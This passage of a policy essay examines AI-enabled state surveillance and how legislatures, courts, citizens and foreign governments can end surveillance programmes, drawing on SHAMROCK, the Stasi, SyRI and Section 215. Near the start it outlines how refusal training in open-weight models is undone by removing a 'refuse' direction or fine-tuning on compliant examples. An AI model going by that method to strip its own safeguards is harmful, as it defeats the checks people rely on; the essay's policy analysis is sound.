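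An agency that has downloaded an open-weight model needs no further permission from the developer, who cannot monitor, update or withdraw that copy. Licences do little to restrain a state. In 2024, researchers linked to China's army described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

Training a model to refuse does not solve this, because whoever holds the model's files can undo the training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a quick method that worked on 13 open models. The researchers ran harmful and harmless requests through each model and compared its internal numbers. The average difference between the two sets was a direction that acted much like a signal to refuse. When they removed that direction from the model's calculations,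 the model answered most of the harmful requests and kept nearly all its other abilities. An engineer can also retrain a model on a small set of examples in which it complies.

Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones at some surveillance tasks. Desai and colleagues tested only one open-weight model, and it identified far fewer of the anonymous reviewers than Fable did. A refusal by the leading companies can therefore deny a government the most capable analysis for a while. It does much less to stop routine work such as translating, summarising and sorting messages. A cheaper model can do that work well enough for a police force that tolerates mistakes.

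When an agency buys from a supplier, a legislature could make the model's refusals more useful by having them reported to someone with authority to act. Claude Gov already scores requests for risk. A law could require any AI system that a surveillance agency uses, including an open-weight model, to record such scores and send them to a court or inspectorate. The supplier would not need to read classified requests, and the military would not need a company's permission. An agency that had removed the refusals from its model would still have to produce the record, and inspectors could send the model test requests to check whether it still refused.

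## Ending a surveillance programme from inside the country and from abroad

An inspector's report or a log of refused requests can show that a surveillance programme should end, but somebody still has to end it. A Senate committee, crowds of East Germans, a Dutch court and a deadlocked US Congress have each ended one. In each case, officials kept some of the surveillance going or revived it later, or tried to.

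### The Church Committee and the law of 1978

In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists for more than a decade. A month later the Senate voted 82–4 for an inquiry, which Senator Frank Church led. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* records that the committee had up to 150 staff, interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents in 16 months.

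Even with those resources, the Church Committee nearly missed the NSA's spying on Americans. Snider, one of the two staff members first assigned to investigate the agency, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that they began without even an organisation chart. The retired NSA employees they found complained about parking spaces. The committee got its lead from the CIA, whose director had ordered staff to report past abuses. The resulting file of about 800 pages mentioned an office in New York where the NSA copied telegrams. The NSA put off explaining this until a leak to the New York Times left it no reason to stay silent.

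Under the programme, SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies had given the government copies of international telegrams since 1945. An NSA official misleadingly told Snider that nobody looked at the Americans' telegrams because staff were too busy with "the real stuff". The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* estimates that in later years analysts reviewed about 150,000 of the telegrams a month. The NSA also picked out messages using "watch lists" of Americans, some of them active in the civil-rights and anti-war movements.

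President Ford asked the committee not to publish what it knew about SHAMROCK. The committee published it anyway and named the companies, which it could do because the Senate had let it release classified information by majority vote. Snider knew of no other congressional committee that had overruled a president in this way.

Both programmes had stopped by then. Justice Department officials had found the watch lists in 1973 while checking a criminal case for wiretaps, and doubted that they were legal. The Defense Secretary ended SHAMROCK in May 1975. The inquiry's main achievement was making such programmes harder to restart. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required court orders for national-security wiretaps inside the country.

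Those barriers held for 23 years, until President Bush bypassed the court with the NSA's warrantless programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) says he renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, which comes to roughly 40 renewals by January 2007. A renewal deadline is a weak check when the office that wants the power also decides whether to renew it. Each renewal came with a threat assessment, which the CIA prepared until ODNI took over in 2005. The CIA's analysts did not know at first what the assessments were for. The CIA director's chief of staff added a paragraph recommending that the surveillance be authorised, which a White House official had originally supplied.

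### The occupation of the Stasi's offices

On the morning of 4 December 1989, people in the East German city of Erfurt saw dark smoke rising from the Stasi's district headquarters and guessed that officers were burning files. WordDisk's *Federal Commissioner for the Stasi Records* recounts that a group called Women for Change occupied the building with help from other citizens and stored files in the prison next door. People in other cities followed their example.

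The Berlin headquarters kept working until 15 January 1990, according to *Occupying the Stasi Headquarters*. Several thousand demonstrators entered it that evening, and the officers on duty did not resist. But staff had been removing and destroying files since late November, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Storming of the Stasi Headquarters (January 15, 1990)*.

The government had meanwhile set up two new intelligence services, neither of which lasted. The Berliner's *The storming of the Stasi headquarters on January 15 1990* calls them fronts for the Stasi and says that about 20,000 people demonstrated outside parliament on 11 January.

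The citizens who occupied the Stasi office in Erfurt needed to know only where it was and that the smoke meant files were being burned. Today an agency could make an encrypted archive unreadable by destroying the key, without any smoke to alert the public, and could keep a copy in another country. The occupation also depended on guards standing aside, which armed robots might not do.

Once inside, the citizens had to decide what to do with files that were evidence of the Stasi's crimes but that a new secret service could have used. In February 1990 the Round Table, where the opposition negotiated with the government, agreed to destroy magnetic tapes of personal data, which a successor could have searched easily. Most of the paper files survived. A law of December 1991 put them under a separate federal commissioner, and people could read what the Stasi had written about them, according to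 the DDR Museum's *From scraps of paper to mountains of files*. Germany's Federal Archives took over the files in 2021, and DW (2020) reports that they remain open.

### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system, combined government data about large numbers of residents and scored them. Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020) explains that people with the highest scores were labelled "worth investigating". An agency could then search its records on them, visit their homes or call them to a hearing.

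A group of human-rights lawyers, privacy organisations and other claimants, including two individuals, sued the state. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled on 5 February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

The claimants did not have to show how SyRI reached its scores. The court criticised a "serious lack of transparency" and found too few safeguards, so the government's secrecy counted against it. This is an important precedent for AI, because claimants can seldom inspect a model that the state refuses to describe.

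The court did not decide whether SyRI discriminated against anyone. Rechtenadvies (2020), a Dutch legal blog, wrote that the ruling had removed SyRI's legal basis but not the system itself, and expected the government to repair the law or build a replacement. The authorities stopped using SyRI, but in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law that critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI". It lets certain partnerships of public bodies and companies pool data to fight serious crime and fraud.

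### The phone-records power that lapsed

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the 2001 attacks, let the US government demand business records for national-security investigations. The NSA used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until Congress replaced that programme with a narrower one in 2015. The new programme cost more than $100 million over three years and repeatedly produced data errors. The NSA had stopped using it before the law lapsed, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) described it as dormant.

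Congress originally set Section 215 to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions of that deadline. In March 2020 the House passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms, and the Senate passed a 77-day extension with none. According to EFF, the House then left Washington without voting on the Senate's version, so the power expired although neither chamber had voted to end it.

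The FBI could still use the expired powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline, and the Department of Justice (2020) told two senators that the FBI had done so in a limited number of cases. In newer investigations, the FBI could demand records only from a few kinds of business, such as airlines and hotels. The department said that the FBI had not used the president's own powers instead, but that subpoenas and other orders might sometimes replace the expired powers. It also complained of "critical gaps", which suggests that the lapse had some effect.

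Congress needed no secret information to let Section 215 lapse, whereas the Church Committee depended on a CIA file and a press leak. A secret agency can obstruct an investigation for months by hiding documents, but that does not prevent a law from expiring on schedule.

### What it takes to keep a programme from returning

A useful expiry clause puts the legislature in charge of renewing the law. It should also end any orders issued under the law, because otherwise collection can continue after the law expires, as Sledge reports about Section 702. An exception for investigations already under way needs its own end date, because an investigation of a terrorist group or a foreign spy service can last for decades.

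The clause should also say what happens to the data, since better models could later analyse whatever the agency keeps. Deletion has to cover backups, search indexes, lists of suspects and any model trained on the data. The agency may also have used that model's answers to train another, so inspectors need a record of what each model was trained on.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. For a spy agency, the safest course is usually to retrain from a version of the model that predates the surveillance data. To test for leftover data, inspectors could add invented people with random eight-digit phone numbers to the database before training. If a model later completes one of those numbers, it has almost certainly learned from the data, since a guess would succeed once in 100 million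 tries. Even if it completes none of them, it may still retain other information from the database.

Courts and victims may need some of the data the agency deletes. An outside archive could keep a sealed copy for them, as Germany's commissioner did with the Stasi's paper files, but the agency must lose its access first.

Legislatures can also cut off funding, which works best on expensive programmes. Hemisphere, which the New York Times exposed in 2013, pays AT&T to search trillions of call records for police. Wyden (2023) told the attorney general that the White House suspended its funding for Hemisphere in 2013, but that the programme continued on other federal money under the name "Data Analytical Services". White House funding resumed in 2017, paused in 2021 and restarted in 2022. It totalled only about $6.2 million between 2009 and 2022, which another budget could easily cover. AI analysis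 is getting cheaper every year, so a spending ban should cover every source of funds. It should also name the activity rather than the programme, because programmes can be renamed, as Hemisphere was.

Whistleblowers matter most when few people know about a programme. For most of SHAMROCK's history, one lower-level manager at a time had continuing responsibility for it, and the NSA's deputy director could go years without hearing about it. An AI system might need even fewer staff. Legal protection should therefore cover the supplier's engineers and contractors, and let them go directly to a court or a legislative committee. The CIA's file also suggests asking employees regularly, under legal protection, whether they know of abuses, since many people who would never approach a journalist will answer a question.

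Finally, a government that cannot work without a system will not switch it off. Suppose an agency replaces 900 of its 1,000 analysts with AI and can train 150 new ones a year. Rebuilding the staff would take six years, and few legislators would vote to go that long with hardly any intelligence. A law could set a minimum number of trained people and require them to do the work without AI for several days each year. It should also keep surveillance separate from the systems that run hospitals and pay pensions, so that the country can end surveillance without interrupting those services, as East Germans could when they closed the Stasi.

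### When officials turn the system on their overseers

American agencies have spied on politicians before. The Church Committee found local, state and federal elected officials among the targets of COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret programme to disrupt political groups. Senator Cruz's office (2023) published a letter accusing the Justice Department of covertly surveilling lawyers who advised congressional oversight committees. A letter to AT&T from Senator Johnson's office (2025) cited an allegation that the FBI had spied on eight Republican senators. Both letters' accusations come from politicians with an interest in the matter and concern conventional investigations rather than AI. Still, an investigator who can see whom an overseer calls may learn who the overseer's sources are.

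The rules for searching Section 702 data give politicians and journalists some protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024), FBI staff need the deputy director's approval to search for an elected official, a candidate or a journalist. If they search for a member of Congress, the director must promptly tell that member and the congressional leadership, unless this would impede an investigation. But the FBI's leaders grant the approval and decide whether the exception applies, so these rules offer little protection from them.

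An expiry clause makes intimidation harder because officials have to win over more legislators to keep a surveillance power. Suppose 200 of the 435 members of the US House support the power and 235 oppose it. If the power is permanent, opponents can pass a repeal, but the president can veto it. Overriding the veto takes 290 votes if everyone is present, so the power survives without officials threatening anybody. If the power has to be renewed, officials must win over 18 opponents in the House, and they need a majority in the Senate as well.

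An agency that can read every member's messages may have little trouble finding eighteen with something to hide. For this reason, the strongest safeguards take effect when nobody acts. A frightened legislature may be unable to pass a repeal, start an inquiry or protect a source, but it may also fail to pass a renewal, and the programme would then lapse.

Officials can keep a programme running after the law authorising it expires, much as the White House bypassed the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2001. Encrypting the database would make this harder if it needed a new key every month and outsiders released the key only while the law was in force. The key could be split among five people, any three of whom could release it together, so that one person giving in to pressure would not be enough to unlock the database.

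If each of five keyholders has a 20 per cent chance of yielding to pressure, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three yield is about 6 per cent. If the system gives officials enough information to raise each person's chance of yielding to 60 per cent, the chance that at least three yield rises to 68 per cent, which is higher than the 60 per cent chance that a single keyholder would yield. The lock therefore has to be in place before officials gain that power, and the keyholders have to be people whose communications the agency cannot read. The lock also fails if staff have kept an unencrypted copy.

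| Means of ending surveillance | How officials could defeat it | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative inquiry | Read its plans and identify its sources | A right to documents and to publish by majority vote |
| Lawsuit | Withhold the evidence or put pressure on judges | A rule that unexplained secrecy counts against the state |
| Expiry clause | Pressure legislators into renewing, or carry on regardless | Outside keyholders, and legal liability for companies that continue |
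| Deletion | Keep a hidden copy | A list of all copies and models, with planted records |
| Budget cut | Use another fund | A ban on the activity, whatever pays for it |
| Whistleblowing | Identify the source from messages or writing style | A way to report in person, and protection for contractors |
| Human staff | Dismiss them | A legal minimum, and pay that officials cannot stop |

Company liability gives someone outside government a reason to refuse to take part. The telegraph companies worried from the start that SHAMROCK was illegal. Officials kept them in it by assuring them that the government would not prosecute, although the Defense Secretary warned them in 1947 that he could not bind his successors. Such a promise would protect companies much less if the law let customers sue for damages, unless Congress later granted the companies immunity, as it did in 2008 for those that had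 helped with Bush's programme.

Most of these tools depend on someone who is willing to act and hard for the government to intimidate. If no one inside the country fits that description, people abroad may.

### Export controls and sanctions

Foreign governments can try to deny a surveillance state the equipment it needs. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also studied facial recognition and protest in China, compiled 1,636 AI export deals with buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies had 201 of the facial recognition deals and American companies had 128.

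Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. American AI exports showed no such pattern, and neither did China's exports of other advanced technology. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but they may not have caused it, because a government that is already becoming more repressive has more reason to buy surveillance AI. A count of deals also gives a contract for one airport the same weight as a contract for a whole country.

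Controls by one supplier country achieve little. If the United States had blocked all 128 of its deals, the buyers could have turned to China. Controls work better where democracies make something that others cannot easily replace. European Union rules from 2021 can require a licence for surveillance technology that might be used for internal repression, even if it is not on the standard control list, but they cover only exports from the EU.

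Sanctions on suppliers have a similar limit. In October 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to 28 Chinese organisations, including Hikvision, over repression in Xinjiang. Hikvision was still launching new video-analysis products in 2026. Sanctions hurt a company most when it depends on foreign parts, banks or customers, and a company that sells heavily to its own government can survive without many of these. Sanctions may deter a smaller firm that hopes to sell in democracies.

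Advanced AI chips are harder to replace than cameras, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. How much this limits surveillance depends on what a government wants to analyse. Suppose a chip running a small model can process 10,000 tokens a second. By the earlier estimate, 100 million people produce 4 trillion tokens a day, which would take about 4,600 chips to read. Doing the same for China's 1.4 billion people would take about 65,000 chips, and interpreting one frame a second from 700 million cameras would take 17.5 million chips.

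A determined state could probably make, smuggle or rent enough chips to read its population's messages, but not enough to run a general-purpose model on every camera feed. Specialised models that recognise only faces need far less computing power, so chip controls would not stop a police force from tracking people by camera. The controls do more to slow the training of stronger AI. Open-weight models also weaken the controls, because a government can download a capable model for free and needs chips only to run it.

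Export controls also do not limit surveillance by the exporting country. The United States can stop a chip from reaching a Chinese police bureau, but the FBI can still buy the same chip.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty can cover a government's conduct at home. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation that set up the European Court of Human Rights, opened a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature. Countries outside Europe can also join. The convention requires parties to ensure that AI does not violate human rights or undermine democratic institutions, and to give people ways to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights.

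But the convention does not require them to apply these rules to AI activities that protect their national security, and it leaves out national defence entirely. Activities exempted for national security must still comply with international human-rights law and respect democratic institutions. A government that used an intelligence service's AI against opposition candidates would violate that requirement. The violation would be hard to discover, since the agency that claims the exemption also holds the evidence, and the convention has no court of its own.

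For European countries, the older European Convention on Human Rights is therefore the stronger protection. The Dutch judges relied on it in the SyRI case, and the Dutch parliament could not amend it alone. People who lose in their own courts can take a case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where their government does not appoint most of the judges. A country can leave the convention, as Russia's exit in 2022 showed, so it protects people mainly while their government is willing to stay in it.

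A stronger AI treaty could narrow the exemption to named operations and let cleared inspectors from other countries examine how a system works. Governments would resist, because the inspectors would also learn what an agency cannot see. Comparing encrypted lists, as described earlier, might help answer some questions, such as whether an agency is targeting members of parliament.

### Keeping democracies ahead

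In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy", in which democracies keep a lead in AI so that autocracies cannot use it to dominate the world. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and delay its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the coalition's opponents would become isolated and might decide they had more to gain by cooperating.

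The case for a democratic lead in AI is strongest if the alternative is a lead by a government that already runs mass surveillance. A democratic lead would also preserve the freer rivals that have made totalitarian rule harder to sustain. Amodei runs a company that would profit from rapid development and from limits on its Chinese competitors, so the argument needs careful examination, but his interest does not refute it.

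The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so a country that won the AI race would lose power to its own machines. A lead could help with this control problem if the coalition used the time for safety research. A six-month lead gives a developer up to six months to test a dangerous system, but only if the developer is willing to let its rivals catch up.

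Even if the AI can be controlled, the problem of who controls the leader remains. Other countries could not restrain a state with overwhelming military superiority. Its own citizens might not be able to either, because a lead large enough to defeat foreign armies would also be large enough to suppress a revolt. Voters can remove a government with such a lead, provided it does not use the AI to stop them.

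Amodei addressed the danger in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance. A month later the Pentagon punished his company for keeping that restriction. This is direct evidence for the objection, because the government best placed to lead such a coalition would not accept the limit from a supplier.

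A coalition would be safer if several members could build and run advanced AI independently, so that no single government could use the coalition's lead in AI on its own. However, each extra copy of a powerful model would be another target for spies, and dividing the chips would slow everyone down. Members could also make a legal ban on domestic mass surveillance a condition of access to one another's chips and models. This would bind a country that depended on its partners for either, but it would do little to bind the United States, which designs most of the leading chips and has some of the strongest models, unless Congress passed the ban.
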